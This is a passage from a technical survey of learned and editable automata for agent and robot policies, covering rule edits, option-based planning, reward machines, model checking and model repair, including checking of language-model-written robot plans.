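The automaton learner has two advantages over the LSTM that have little to do with automata. It is given the rules for how the agent moves, and it starts from the assumptions above. On the two errand tasks that the table leaves out, which have more goals but fewer obstacles, the LSTM also succeeded in over 98% of test runs. The automaton learner's lunchbox score is well above the 2019 network's 83.2%. This gain fits the suspicion that learned movements held the older network back, since the new learner starts with the correct ones, but the two learners differ in other ways too.

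### Fetching the key before checking the cabinet

In the cabinet task, the agent checks whether a cabinet is locked, gets a key and unlocks it if necessary, and then opens it. Checking, seeing the lock, unlocking and opening all happen at almost the same spot, so Araki and colleagues gave each its own cell on a 10 by 10 grid, inside a small area they call a well. The automaton has five working states, S0 to S4, plus the goal G and the trap T. An earlier cabinet search by Leech used the 2019 network and added planning for steps with more than one possible outcome.

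The researchers then supposed that the robot already knows the cabinet is locked. Going to the cabinet before getting the key would waste a trip, so they edited the learned table to make the robot fetch the key first. In the unedited table, the robot has yet to check the cabinet in state S0, needs the key in S2, and has to unlock the cabinet in S4.

| Automaton state | Proposition | After the edit | Intended effect |
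|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | check the cabinet | leads to T | the robot avoids the cabinet for now |
| S0 | get the key | leads to S2 | the key comes first |
| S2 | get the key | no longer advances the task | the robot does not look for a key again |
| S2 | check the cabinet | advances the task to S4 | the robot goes to the cabinet |
| S4 | get the key | leads to T | the robot unlocks the cabinet |

The last entry covers picking up the key in S4, where the robot already has it. Experts had no reason to pick up the key twice, so the recordings contain little evidence about that combination, and the learned entry could be a guess. Sending it to the trap overrides any such guess. The researchers gave the simpler reason that the edit makes the agent certain to unlock the cabinet.

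On the robot arm, the unedited rule succeeded in 20 of 20 trials and the edited rule in 17 of 20. Araki and colleagues attributed all three failures to the hardware, such as the hand dropping an object or losing its grip on the key. With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance. It could also be an indirect effect of the edit, because the edited rule makes the robot handle the key every time, while the unedited rule requires this only when the cabinet is locked. The researchers did not report how many of the unedited trials had a locked cabinet. They reported no simulated runs for the edited table, so the 20 robot trials are the only reported measurement of the edit.

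The edit assumes that the cabinet is locked. Under the old rule, checking the cabinet led to a state in which the robot observed whether it was locked, and the edited rule skips that state. If the cabinet were unlocked, the robot would observe this in S4, where no expert run had shown the learner what should follow. A person could predict from the table that the robot fetches the key first, but not what it does if the cabinet is unlocked.

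### Correcting a car that runs red lights

The driving task takes place on a 14 by 14 grid. The car has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, prefer the right lane to the left, and wait at a red light until it turns green.

Araki and colleagues used this task to show how a person could repair a rule learned from bad drivers. In the faulty table, a red light in the initial state leads to the "red light" state with probability 0.9 and back to the initial state with probability 0.1. A car that stays in the initial state ignores the light and drives on. They moved the 0.1 to the "red light" entry, making it 1.0, and tested each table 1,000 times. The car ran 9.88% of red lights with the faulty table and none with the corrected one.

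This is the clearest numerical prediction in this group's work. Someone who read the faulty table would have forecast violations at about 10% of red lights, and at none after the edit. The fraction carries over directly to behaviour because it sets the car's chance of being in each state when it reaches the light. The researchers measured only violations and did not report whether the corrected car still reached its goal as often or kept to the right lane as before, so the result does not show whether the edit had side effects.

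It also provides little evidence about learning from bad drivers. The 2019 paper by Araki and colleagues introduces the example with the word "suppose" and describes the table as modelling such a scenario. A shortest-path algorithm that followed the correct rules generated the demonstrations for all the paper's tasks, and the paper describes no recordings of drivers who broke those rules. The researchers therefore appear to have set up the faulty table to represent the result of faulty demonstrations.

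The example also predates the label-free learner, although the 2021 paper includes it. The 2018 poster by Araki and colleagues shows the same table, with 90.12% (100% minus 9.88%) for the unsafe version. The table's states (initial, left lane, red light) match the driving automaton that the 2019 network learned.

Real violations might not have produced an error that was so easy to correct. The 2019 network learns its table from state labels. If a car stops being "in the initial state" whenever it reaches a red light, the label will be "red light" whether the driver waits or not, and the network will learn a probability of 1.0. The driver's lapse would affect the rewards or movements that the network fits to the driver's actions, and a person could not remove it by changing one table entry. The label-free learner could in principle represent lapses with a fractional entry, but its starting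 weights discourage fractions, and the researchers did not report training it on faulty runs.

### A green light that became a goal

The label-free learner's driving agent succeeded in all 1,800 test runs, but the rule in its table differs from the intended one. The intended automaton moves the car to a waiting state at a red light and releases it at a green light, whereas in the learned table, reaching the goal counts only after the car has been to a green light.

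Araki and colleagues traced the error to the recordings, in which the car always passes a green light on its way to the goal. "Reach the goal" and "pass a green light, then reach the goal" therefore describe the same drives. The learned table also represents waiting at red lights differently. A red light moves the car from S0 to S1, a copy of S0 with a lower reward. The car then waits because it needs a green light to finish the task and the light ahead is about to turn green.

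The two rules differ on roads unlike the training roads. The cases below are derived from the researchers' description of the table, and the researchers did not run them. The example road has five cells in a row, with the car in cell 1 and the goal, G, in cell 5. The only reward is 1 for entering G, and the discount is 0.9.

| Road | Intended rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Green light in cell 3 | four steps to the goal, value 0.729 | four steps to the goal, value 0.729 |
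| No light | four steps to the goal, value 0.729 | goal unreachable, value 0 |
| Green light one cell behind the car | four steps to the goal, value 0.729 | one step back, then five forward, value 0.59 |

On the road without a light, G is unreachable, so every cell has the same value and the car has no reason to drive towards the goal. The learned rewards would still steer it away from the left lane and obstacles, but the planner's tie-breaking would determine where it went.

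Red lights are a more serious problem. Since S1 is a copy of S0, driving off before the light changes does not lead to the trap, so the car might do better to run a red light if another light further on were already green. The car needs only one green light, and after that nothing in the description gives it a reason to wait at a second light. It would drive through on red unless the table happens to penalise red lights in that later state.

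Suppose a person notices that the car cannot finish on roads without lights, and edits the table so that the goal leads to G from S0 and S1. The car can now finish on those roads, but it no longer has a reason to wait at a red light, because it waited only when it needed a green one to finish. The edit would look correct to anyone who believed the table contained a rule about stopping. A proper repair has to restore the intended automaton, which has one state for the left lane, another for waiting at a red light, and a transition to the trap for leaving early. This requires no extra states, because the intended automaton has the same number as the learned one.

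The test runs could not have revealed any of this, since the test roads have the same feature as the training roads. A perfect score shows that the learned rule and the intended rule agree in the tested situations, but not that an entry means what its label suggests. One recording of a car reaching its goal on a road without lights would have helped more than many more of the usual recordings, because the learned table gives the car no reason to make that drive.

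### One key order instead of a rule about doors

The dungeon is the key-and-door task from the 2019 paper, in which the agent must not pass a door before it has the matching key. The label-free learner found a fixed sequence instead of that rule: key A, door A, key D, door D, key B, door B, key C, door C, goal. It succeeded in all test runs because the rooms allow no other order.

Araki and colleagues describe the sequence as a valid set of rules that is still easy to interpret, which is true of the dungeon where the agent trained. But the learned table has nine working states. The 2019 network, learning from the same kind of runs, found five because it did not treat the doors as separate steps. Both tables led to a 100% success rate, so the success rate could not be used to decide which one a person should edit.

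The learner could not have learned the full rule in any case. An automaton for that rule has to record which of the four keys the agent holds, which gives 16 combinations, and whether the agent has already visited the goal, which doubles them to 32. A trap state brings the total to 33. The learner considers at most twice as many states as there are propositions, so with 11 propositions, counting "empty", the limit is 22. A simpler version that ignores early visits to the goal needs only 18 states, which is within the limit, but the runs all followed the same order, so nothing in them favoured that version.

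The difference matters if someone changes the map. Suppose key D is in the first room and key A is behind door D. Under the general rule, the agent takes key D, opens door D and gets key A. The learned sequence starts with key A, which the agent can reach only by picking up key D and passing door D while still in S0. Both of those entries are blank in the plot of the learned table because the learner has almost no evidence about them. The planner still needs a probability for each entry, so the agent's behaviour would depend on the starting weights. A reader can tell from the blanks not to predict what the agent will do. The driving table shows no similar gap, because there is plenty of evidence for the green light's role, although all of it comes from roads with lights.

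A learner that reports several candidate rules would make this ambiguity visible. Araki's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Plan by Learning Rules* (2021), used a Bayesian model to infer a distribution over LTL formulas from expert runs. Such a distribution could include both "reach the goal" and "reach the goal after a green light", and a person who knows what traffic lights are for could choose between them before editing the rule.

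## Changing the task when skills are learned separately

The lunchbox, cabinet and driving agents plan one step at a time, which suits only small grids. A robot arm that moves freely has no list of cells to plan over. The Logical Options Framework (LOF), which Araki and colleagues published in 2021, avoids this problem by having the agent learn its movements first and then plan only the order in which to use them. This makes it easy to change the order of a task but hard to change what the agent must avoid.

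### Options and the school run

An option is a reusable skill, such as "drive to the shop", that runs for as many steps as it needs. Sutton and colleagues introduced the idea in 1999. An option has a policy for choosing each step, a set of states where it can start, and a condition for stopping. It also gives the planner the total reward expected between start and finish, and where the option will end, discounted by how long it takes. With these, a planner can treat a drive of a hundred steps as a single move.

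Araki and colleagues illustrate their framework, LOF, with a parent who has to go shopping, collect the child from school and go home without driving into the lake. If the partner calls to say that they will collect the child, the parent only has to go shopping and go home. The shop, the school and home are subgoals, and each has its own option. The lake is a safety proposition, something to avoid. The phone call is an event proposition, something that affects the task but that the agent cannot control.

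A person writes the rule as an LTL formula, and SPOT converts only the part about errands into this automaton, so the agent does not learn it from demonstrations. The basic version of LOF represents the lake only as a cost in the environment model. In the delivery task used in the experiments, where a truck takes packages around a grid, every step has a cost of 1 and entering an obstacle adds 1,000.

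Learning has two stages. First, the agent learns one option for each subgoal by reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and adjusting to the rewards. Each option can start anywhere and stops only at its subgoal. Then a planner runs value iteration over automaton states and options:

1. Q(f, s, o) = R_o(s) + V(f′, s_o)
2. V(f, s) = max over o of Q(f, s, o)

R_o(s) is the total reward for running option o from place s, which is negative because every step has a penalty. The option ends at place s_o, and f′ is the automaton state that the table gives for reaching s_o from automaton state f. This form omits events and applies to the experiments' settings, which have no discount and weight all automaton states equally.

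### Rearranging the errands

The researchers also use a shorter rule, "go shopping or collect the child, then go home". Suppose the trips in a small town take these numbers of steps, at a cost of 1 per step:

| From | To the shop | To the school | To home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Shop | – | 6 | 3 |
| School | 6 | – | 7 |
| Home | 3 | 7 | – |

The first errand moves the automaton from S0 to S1, and reaching home in S1 leads to G. In S1, the trip home is worth −3 from the shop and −7 from the school. From the start, shopping first is worth −4 − 3 = −7, and going to the school first is worth −3 − 7 = −10. The agent therefore goes shopping, although the school is nearer. Araki and colleagues tested a baseline that always picks the next errand with the smallest immediate penalty. Here it would go to the school, for a total of −10.

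Suppose a user changes the rule to "go home or collect the child, then go shopping", which the researchers also use as an example. This changes four table entries. In S0, home now leads to S1 and the shop keeps the agent in S0. In S1, the shop now leads to G and home keeps the agent in S1. Going home first is worth −5 − 3 = −8, and going to the school first is worth −3 − 6 = −9, so the agent drives home and then to the shop. It needs no further driving practice because the distances are the same as before.

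Araki and colleagues measured how long such replanning takes in three simulated environments: the delivery grid, a two-jointed arm that reaches for coloured balls, and an arm that packs food into a lunchbox. They trained the options once and had the planner use them for four tasks. These were a fixed sequence, a choice between two subgoals, a task with a part that could be cancelled, and a combination of all three. Replanning took 10 to 50 steps, whereas learning the original policy had taken tens of thousands.

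A version that used Q-learning for the plan needed about 50 to 250 steps with the same options. Q-learning estimates values from trial runs, so it does not need the transition table. The gap shows how much a readable table helps when the task changes. An agent that had the options but no automaton could not complete the tasks.

Even value iteration needs more rounds than the town example suggests. A person can work backwards from G in two lines, but the algorithm starts with every value at zero, so a plan that never finishes has a low estimated cost until enough rounds have added up its costs.

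These results are more informative about side effects than the lunchbox robot's choice ratios were. In the delivery grid, the total reward includes a penalty for obstacles, so a plan that cut through one would lose 1,000 and could not reach the best score. The other two environments have no obstacles, and each figure for the lunchbox arm comes from only two runs.

The paper's discussion claims that changing the automaton alters the policy "in a direct and predictable way". The experiments did not test this with people, since the researchers wrote all four tasks themselves and nobody recorded a prediction. The way LOF works still gives the claim some support, because replanning does not change the options. A new order of errands can only change which trips the agent makes, not how it drives from the shop to home.

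### What the guarantee covers

Theorem 3.1 of the paper makes part of this prediction formal. It compares LOF's plan with the best policy that could choose every single step afresh while keeping track of the automaton state. If the options are optimal, LOF's plan earns the same expected reward and completes the task, under these conditions:

- Each subgoal corresponds to exactly one state of the environment, and the agent can get there from anywhere.
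- Every step has a finite cost, and an option stops only at its subgoal. Never arriving would then cost infinitely much, so the best policy always arrives.
- From every automaton state, the agent can reach the goal state G through subgoals alone, so completing the task never depends on an event such as a phone call.
- A run ends only when the automaton reaches G, so the best plan always finishes.
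- The agent knows from the start which events will happen.

Without the last condition, the agent still completes the task but may take a less efficient route. For example, a parent who learns of the partner's call only after arriving at the school has made an unnecessary trip.

The proof depends on the first condition. Because each subgoal is a single place, how the agent got there doesn't affect the rest of the trip. The optimal trip therefore consists of the optimal legs in the best order. The options supply the legs, and the planner finds the order.

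The theorem applies to any automaton that meets the conditions, including one a user has just edited. A user can therefore predict, before running anything, that the agent will complete the new task optimally. This prediction is weaker for the two arms because their options are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which may not be optimal, and their subgoals are small regions instead of single states.

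"Completes the task" refers only to the errands. Entering the lake has a finite cost and never finishing has an infinite one, so the agent will drive through the lake if the only road to the school runs through it. Even if there is another road, with the delivery task's costs the agent would cross one lake cell to avoid a detour of more than about 1,000 extra steps. If a user adds an errand behind a lake, the agent would therefore do the errand and break the rule, even though the user never edited the rule. Araki and colleagues point out that ending a run at the first violation reverses this priority, so the agent obeys the rule and may leave the task unfinished.

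### Why a safety rule costs more to change

Suppose the short road from the shop to home crosses a bridge, and a user adds "never use the bridge" to the original errand rule. The automaton contains only errands, so it and the plan stay the same. The option for going home still uses the bridge, because the agent learned that route when crossing the bridge carried no penalty. The edit has no effect until the agent retrains its options with the new penalty.

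Retraining can also change the order of errands. If the trip from the shop to home takes 8 steps without the bridge, shopping first takes 4 + 8 = 12 steps, while going to the school first still takes 10. The agent now collects the child, although the user asked only for a different road. A person could predict this only by knowing the lengths of the new routes as well as the rule.

An agent that plans every step does not have this difficulty. In the cabinet task, redirecting one table entry made the robot avoid the cabinet, and the planner found the new route by itself. LOF's planner does not work with individual steps, so it cannot reroute them. Araki and colleagues add that replanning is not enough because a safety proposition can be true in many places, so a change to it can affect the best route from anywhere.

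Similarly worded rules can take different amounts of work to edit. "Go to a, then b" sets an order. "Never go to b before a" makes b something to avoid, at least for a while, so it belongs with the safety rules. LOF can handle it by adding a copy of b, called a safety twin, that acts as a safety proposition. The options then have to learn how to move both while b is forbidden and after it is allowed.

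| Edit to the school run | What has to be redone |
|---|---|
| Collect the child before shopping | the plan |
| Leave out the shopping | the plan |
| Stop at the post office too | one new option, then the plan |
| Never use the bridge | the existing options, then the plan |
| Never go home before collecting the child | the existing options, with a safety twin for home, then the plan |

### Reward machines

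In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, which are automata whose transitions also carry rewards. The usual learning method gives each automaton state its own sub-policy, which chooses every action while the automaton is in that state. In LOF, each option instead belongs to a subgoal and is not tied to any particular automaton.

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) describe the learning rule in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*. After an action takes the agent from place s to s′ and the automaton from state u to u′, the estimated value of that action in u moves towards this target:

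r(u, u′) + γ · max over a′ of Q_u′(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward on the automaton's transition, and Q_u′ gives the estimated value of each next action a′ in the new automaton state. The sub-policy for one state therefore depends on the values in the states that follow it.

With the first errand rule, the sub-policy for S0 drives to the shop and the one for S1 drives home. After the rule changes to "go home or collect the child, then go shopping", reaching the shop in S0 no longer advances the task. The old sub-policy still assigns value to arriving there, so the agent would probably stay near the shop and make no progress. If it did reach S1, the sub-policy for that state would take it home, although the edited rule requires the shop. Araki and colleagues conclude that a changed automaton comes with no guarantee unless the agent retrains its sub-policies.

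Under the learning rule, a sub-policy depends only on its own automaton state and those that can follow it, so an edit can leave other sub-policies intact. If the user changes only which first errand counts, the sub-policy for S1 remains correct and only the one for S0 needs retraining. If the user changes the last errand from "home" to "the grandparents' house", every sub-policy has to change. In a longer task, an edit near the end therefore requires the most retraining.

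Reward machines can still earn more reward than LOF when the guarantee's first condition fails. Suppose the shop has two entrances. The front one is 3 steps from the start and 6 from home, and the back one is 4 steps from the start and 2 from home. LOF's option for the shop uses the front entrance because it is nearer, so the whole trip takes 9 steps. A reward machine's sub-policies account for the rest of the trip, so they use the back entrance and take 6 steps.

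Something similar happened with the two-jointed arm. Each coloured ball was a small region that the arm could enter at different points and speeds. LOF's options were trained only to reach the ball, while the reward machine could learn to swing through one ball on the way to the next. The reward machine eventually earned more reward, but it needed roughly ten times as many training steps. According to the paper's main text, this was true of the continuous environments in general, but according to its appendix, the reward machine did not find a solution for the lunchbox arm within 10 million steps, so the result comes only from the two-jointed arm.

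The difference in training time is weak evidence for comparing the two designs, because the researchers set the reward machine to give a reward only at the end of the task, whereas LOF's options earned one at every subgoal. They expect the reward machine would train about as fast as LOF if it gave a reward at every transition. However, this could also teach the agent to prefer a path with 20 rewarded transitions to a more efficient path with one.

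### Automata that the agent induces for itself

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues combined this kind of learning with an automaton that the agent builds from its own experience. One of their environments is an office on a 9 by 12 grid. One task there is for a robot to fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. A program records which events the robot encounters and whether the run succeeds, fails or stops early. A logic-based learner then finds the smallest automaton that classifies all the recorded runs correctly, and finds a new one whenever a run contradicts it.

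The two versions of the agent store skills differently, which affects how well they cope when the automaton is replaced. The first learns an option for each formula on a transition, such as "coffee and not office". When the automaton changes, the agent keeps these options, can start a new one from the most similar old one, and has to relearn only how to choose between them. The second version, which works like a reward machine, discards everything it has learned at each replacement. In a sample run of the coffee task, the first version recovered quickly and the second needed a few more episodes to catch up.

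An agent doesn't have to forget everything when its automaton changes. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe a method by Xu and colleagues (2020) that keeps the sub-policy of an old automaton state if a new state gives the same rewards for all the recorded runs. Furelos-Blanco's group did not adopt this method because a sub-policy may aim at different subgoals from different places, which makes it unclear what the agent should carry over.

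In all of this, the learner changes the automaton. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared learned automata with handcrafted ones but did not set out to test edits by a person. A person could edit the learned automata, since their transitions carry readable formulas, but two features of these automata could mislead the editor.

Many of the "nots" in the learned conditions have no practical meaning. In the coffee task, the run fails if the robot is in the first automaton state and meets "decoration and not coffee". Here "not coffee" only means that there is no coffee in the same cell as the decoration, though it could be misread as letting a robot with coffee break decorations. The learner adds such conditions so that no event can trigger two transitions at once. Decorations never share a cell with anything else in this environment, so deleting "not coffee" would not change the robot's behaviour.

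The other problem is that the smallest automaton can leave out part of the task. In one example grid, the robot cannot reach the office without passing the coffee. The automaton learned from that grid alone requires only the office, because every run that reaches the office has already passed the coffee. This resembles the green light that became a goal, except that a condition is missing instead of added. A user who wanted tea instead of coffee would find no coffee transition to edit. To reduce the problem, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained the agent on 50 randomly generated grids at once.

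### Learned formulas

An agent can also learn its rule as a formula, as in *Learning Policies by Learning Rules* (Araki, Choi and colleagues, 2022), whose method, HILO, infers LTL formulas. If an agent then uses such a formula with separately learned options, a reader can tell from the formula whether an edit would require retraining them. In ♦((a ∨ b) ∧ ♦c) ∧ □¬o, removing "∨ b" would only require a new plan, whereas replacing o with another proposition would require retraining the options.

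This only works if the formula separates into errands and prohibitions, which a clause such as ¬b U a does not.

### A state machine with a neural controller beneath it

The methods so far assume that someone has defined the propositions. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, presented at a robotics conference in July 2026, describes a method called ENAP that does without them. It starts from recordings of a robot's camera images, arm positions and movements, and builds a Mealy machine, which is an automaton that gives an output with each transition. The output here is a rough movement for the arm. ENAP works in four steps:

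1. A neural network turns each image and arm position into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups similar lists. Each group becomes a symbol, which serves the purpose of a proposition.
2. A second network summarises everything that has happened so far in a recording. Moments with nearly identical summaries count as the same machine state.
3. An algorithm builds the machine from these states. It adds a state whenever a recorded next moment resembles none of the existing ones, and then checks whether the machine can account for every recording.
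4. A third network learns to correct the machine's rough movement, which is the average of the movements recorded for that transition.

In tests on a real arm, ENAP scored 88% at stacking Lego bricks, against 59% for π0.5, a large general-purpose robot model that the researchers had adapted to the task. It scored 94% on each of two other real tasks, against 76% and 65%. This makes it the most capable robot controller among the cases with a learned automaton, but the researchers reported no experiment in which anyone edited the automaton.

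Such an edit would be harder to plan than the lunchbox edits. The symbols are groups of images, and a language model produced the readable names in the researchers' diagrams, such as "Hold", from typical examples. To change what happens at "Hold", a user would first have to find out which situations the group contains. The machine also depends on the network that processes the images. In a peg-insertion task, different networks led to different machines.

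An edit might also have no effect, because the correcting network shares control of the arm. In the Lego task, the brick can lie in one of two places, and the machine has a branch for each. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* explains that the correcting network steers the arm into one branch according to what the camera shows. The machine then chooses its next state partly based on the next symbol.

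Suppose the robot moves −1 for a brick on the left and +1 for one on the right, and the recordings contain equal numbers of both under the same symbol. The machine's rough movement is then the average, 0, and the network adds −1 or +1. If a user deletes the branch for bricks on the right so that the robot ignores them, the rough movement becomes −1.

Training rewarded the network for reproducing the recorded movement whatever the machine proposed. When it sees a brick on the right, it might therefore add +2, and the arm would go right as before. But the machine's only remaining branch leads left, so the machine would move to the state for a brick on the left. Its record of the task would then be wrong, and every later movement would start from that state. Alternatively, the network might add +1, as it did in training, and the arm would stay where it is. The outcome depends on the network's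 weights, so a reader could not predict it from the machine alone.

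## Checking an edited automaton before it runs

When an automaton controls the agent's choices, a program called a model checker can help predict the effects of an edit. It searches all the situations that a finite model of the system can reach to decide whether every possible run satisfies a stated property. If a run breaks the property, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample.

Such a search would have caught the wrong table entry that made the lunchbox robot skip the sandwich in cell 0 and walk over the burger in cell 4 to the banana in cell 5. The property to check is ♦a, "the robot eventually gets the sandwich". From cells 1 and 2 the planner sends the robot to the sandwich, so test runs from there would succeed. From cell 3 the robot goes to cell 4, then to cell 5, and the run ends in G without a. The model checker would report those three cells, and the last step identifies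 the faulty entry.

A finite model has a limited number of situations, so a run that never ends must eventually return to one it has already been in. To check that every request gets an answer, the program therefore looks for a loop that the system can enter after a request and stay in forever without answering.

The computation a check needs depends on the size of the model. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, reports that one of the largest systems checked at the time had 10^120 states, and that the check used special techniques for compressing the search. But the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents, and such techniques do not suit a system that keeps changing.

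### Changes that cannot break a rule

Gordon studied agents that change their own plans while they work but must still obey fixed rules. Her running example has two planetary rovers and a lander. One rule forbids the nearer rover from delivering samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth. The three plans have only two, two and three states, yet she doubts that most readers could tell by inspection whether the combined plan obeys the rule.

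Her plans are automata, but they work differently from the lunchbox table. Each state permits certain actions, and the action taken determines the next state. A plan therefore defines a set of permitted action sequences, and something outside the plan chooses among them. The kitchen robot below has a four-state plan of this type and starts in Ready.

| State | Permitted action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
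| Ready | wait | Ready |
| Ready | grasp | Holding |
| Holding | carry | At box |
| At box | drop | Ready |
| Cleaning | spray | Cleaning |
| Cleaning | rinse | Ready |

No transition leads into Cleaning, because the user has switched cleaning off during lunch. The robot must obey two rules. It must never spray, written □¬spray, which Gordon calls an invariance property. Every grasp must eventually lead to a drop, written □(grasp → ♦drop), which is a response property. Both rules hold in the table.

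Gordon sorts changes by what they do to the transitions. An agent can delete or add a transition. It can also narrow the condition on a transition so that fewer actions trigger it, or widen the condition so that more do. Moving an action from one transition to another combines a removal with an addition.

Deleting or narrowing transitions cannot break a property that held in every run before the edit, because every remaining run was already possible. Such a property doesn't need to be checked again. For example, removing "wait" from Ready leaves a robot that grasps, carries and drops forever, which it could already do.

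The response property stays true even if the user deletes "carry", the action between a grasp and its drop, because the only endless run left is one of waiting, which contains no grasp. A real robot, however, could grasp a sandwich and then have no permitted action. Gordon avoids such dead ends by assuming that the plan always specifies a next state. Even under this assumption, the robot may do nothing useful. If the user deletes "grasp", the robot obeys both rules by waiting for ever.

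Redirecting "carry" to lead from Holding back to Holding is unsafe, because the robot can then grasp something and carry it forever without dropping it. The rule against spraying still holds, because the change makes no new state reachable. If the user instead redirects "wait" from Ready to Cleaning, the robot can spray, even though no one edited the rows for Cleaning.

| Change to one agent's plan | "Never do p" | "Every p leads to q" |
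|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition | still holds | still holds |
| Narrow a condition | still holds | still holds |
| Add a transition | check again | check again |
| Widen a condition | check again | check again |
| Move an action to a transition that already exists, or back to the same state | still holds | check again |
| Move an action to a new transition to another state | check again | check again |

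The guarantees for moved actions fail when several agents each edit their own plan. Widening a condition in one plan can create a new transition in the combined plan, but deleting and narrowing remain safe.

None of this carries over directly to the lunchbox robot, because its automaton records progress and the planner chooses the actions. An edit that removes one way of advancing can therefore send the robot along a route it never took before. After any edit to such a table, the model checker has to search the product model again under the new policy. This search is small for the kitchen, which has 256 pairs of cell and automaton state.

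### Checking only what changed

For the changes that do need a new check, Gordon wrote programs that skip whatever the change could not have affected. She tested them on random plans for three agents with up to 45 states each, or up to 91,125 combined states. After a random change to one table entry, rebuilding the combined plan and checking a "never" rule from scratch took 0.40 seconds. Updating only the affected entries and searching onwards from them took about 0.001 seconds. For response rules, the times were 0.77 and 0.09 seconds. None of these random changes broke a rule, so the times are only for checks that pass.

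The largest speedup came from widened conditions. For a "never" rule, the program only has to check whether the newly permitted action is forbidden. For a response rule, Gordon used a few similar comparisons, which took 6 millionths of a second, compared with 48 minutes for the full search. She reports this as a half-billion-fold speedup.

That figure overstates the shortcut's advantage. The full search was slow partly because it ran a separate search around each suspicious state, and it found 12,553 violations in an average run. The shortcut only warns against a change, without showing what would go wrong. It never misses a change that breaks the rule, but half of its predictions at this size were false alarms. This matters little for an agent that can try another change, but a person who wants one particular edit needs the full search.

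### Finding the smallest repair

A counterexample shows that a rule fails but not how to fix the automaton. In *Model and Program Repair via SAT Solving*, Attie and Saklawi (2007) automated the search for repairs that only delete transitions. Their program translates the automaton and the rule into a true-or-false formula that has a solution exactly when some set of deletions makes the rule hold. A standard solver then finds the deletions or proves that none work. The problem is NP-complete for rules in the branching-time logic CTL, so no known method is fast in every case.

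Many models have probabilities on their transitions, and their rules set limits, such as "the chance of reaching a bad state is at most 5%". Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2011), in *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, look for the cheapest change to the probabilities that meets the limit:

1. The engineer marks the probabilities that may change, and adds an unknown amount to each.
2. A program works out the chance of the bad event as a formula in these unknowns.
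3. An optimiser finds the values that meet the limit at the lowest cost. The cost is typically the sum of the squared changes, with a weight on each.

Their example is a procedure that imitates a die by tossing a coin. The first toss chooses between the faces 1 to 3 and the faces 4 to 6. Let a be the chance that it goes towards 1, and let b and c be the same for the next two tosses. If the third toss goes the other way, the procedure returns to the second toss. The chance of a 1 is therefore:

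P(1) = a · b · c / (1 − b · (1 − c))

With a fair coin this is 0.125 / 0.75, or 1/6. If the rule limits it to 1/8, the smallest repair with equal weights lowers a, b and c from 0.5 to about 0.46, 0.44 and 0.47. If changes to the first toss are weighted ten times as heavily as changes to the third, and changes to the second five times as heavily, the values are about 0.49, 0.47 and 0.39, so most of the change is in the third toss.

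The equal-weight repair also raises the chance of rolling a 4, 5 or 6 from 50% to 54%, because the first toss now goes towards 1 less often. The rule constrains only face 1, so the repair need not keep the other faces fair. Bartocci and colleagues prove that no transition probability in the repaired model differs from the original by more than the largest change the optimiser made, but small differences at each step can still add up over a long run.

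The smallest repair also tends to only just meet the limit. In a second application, an attacker tries to plant false web addresses in a server's memory by guessing the numbers attached to its requests. Bartocci and colleagues calculated how many port numbers the server must choose from to keep the attacker's chance of success at or below 5%. Across ten versions of the model, the server needed 5 to 47 ports, and the attacker's remaining chance was always between 4.5% and 5%. The calculation took less than half a second for the smallest version, with 10 states, and almost nine hours for the largest, with 14,992.

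For the car whose table let it ignore one red light in ten, a limit of 5% would lower the faulty entry only to 0.05. This kind of repair could not remove the fault completely, because its definition does not allow a probability to become zero. Sometimes no repair can satisfy a rule. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of reaching certain states is (8v² + 2) / (4v² + 3), where v is the only adjustable amount. This chance is never less than 2/3, so no value of v can meet a limit below 2/3.

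Later work loosened these restrictions. *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) lets the repair add and delete transitions as well as adjust them. In *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Chen, Hahn and colleagues propose approximate methods for models in which an agent also chooses actions. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues avoid the most demanding computations to handle large models.

### Checking plans that a language model writes

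Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, use model checking on robots that follow plans from language models. What changes in their system is a "skill", a document with three parts: rules in LTL, a piece of code that works out which propositions are true, and a template for plans. The system revises it in a loop:

1. A language model, GPT-5-nano, writes a skill from the task, the robot's commands and a list of fixed safety rules.
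2. A model checker called NuSMV tests whether the skill's own rule is compatible with the safety rules. One early skill told the robot to drive forward when it saw a person, although a safety rule required it to stop.
3. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a plan from the skill.
4. A program turns the plan into an automaton with one state for each command, and uses the skill's code to label each state with propositions.
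5. NuSMV checks the automaton against all the rules. If one fails, the first language model receives a note of the failure and rewrites the skill.

The researchers tested this on a wheeled robot and a quadcopter with 11 rules, such as stopping after seeing a person and staying below 10 metres. They measured the share of rules that a plan satisfies. This share reached about 95% after seven rounds of revision, while a method that revised plain instructions instead of a structured skill levelled off near 85%. In the comparison with other planners, VASO scored 97.2% according to the abstract and 96.6% according to the main text. A model fine-tuned on the checker's feedback scored 93.5% and took about four times as long to train.

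A score of 97.2% is the share of rules satisfied, and the share of plans with no violations can be lower. If each plan faces five rules and each bad plan breaks one of them, 14 plans in 100 break a rule. The main safeguard is that the checker can reject those plans before the robot moves. The revised skill is not guaranteed to produce plans that follow the rules, because NuSMV checks one plan at a time and the language model writes a new plan for each task. On new tasks of the same kind, without further revision, plans satisfied 92% to 100% of the rules and completed 80% to 96% of the tasks.

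A revision can satisfy every rule and still change something else, as one repair to a quadcopter's plan shows. The original plan had the drone climb at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds, which took it slightly past the 10-metre limit before the next command arrived. The revised skill halved the climbing speed and kept the duration the same. The drone now stays within the limit, but it flies its square at 5 metres instead of 10. The task did not specify a height, so the checker found no violation.

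### What a passed check takes for granted

A model checker's result applies only to the model it checks. Someone also has to supply the property to check, and if they copy it from a learned rule that differs from the intended one, an automaton with the same mistake will pass.

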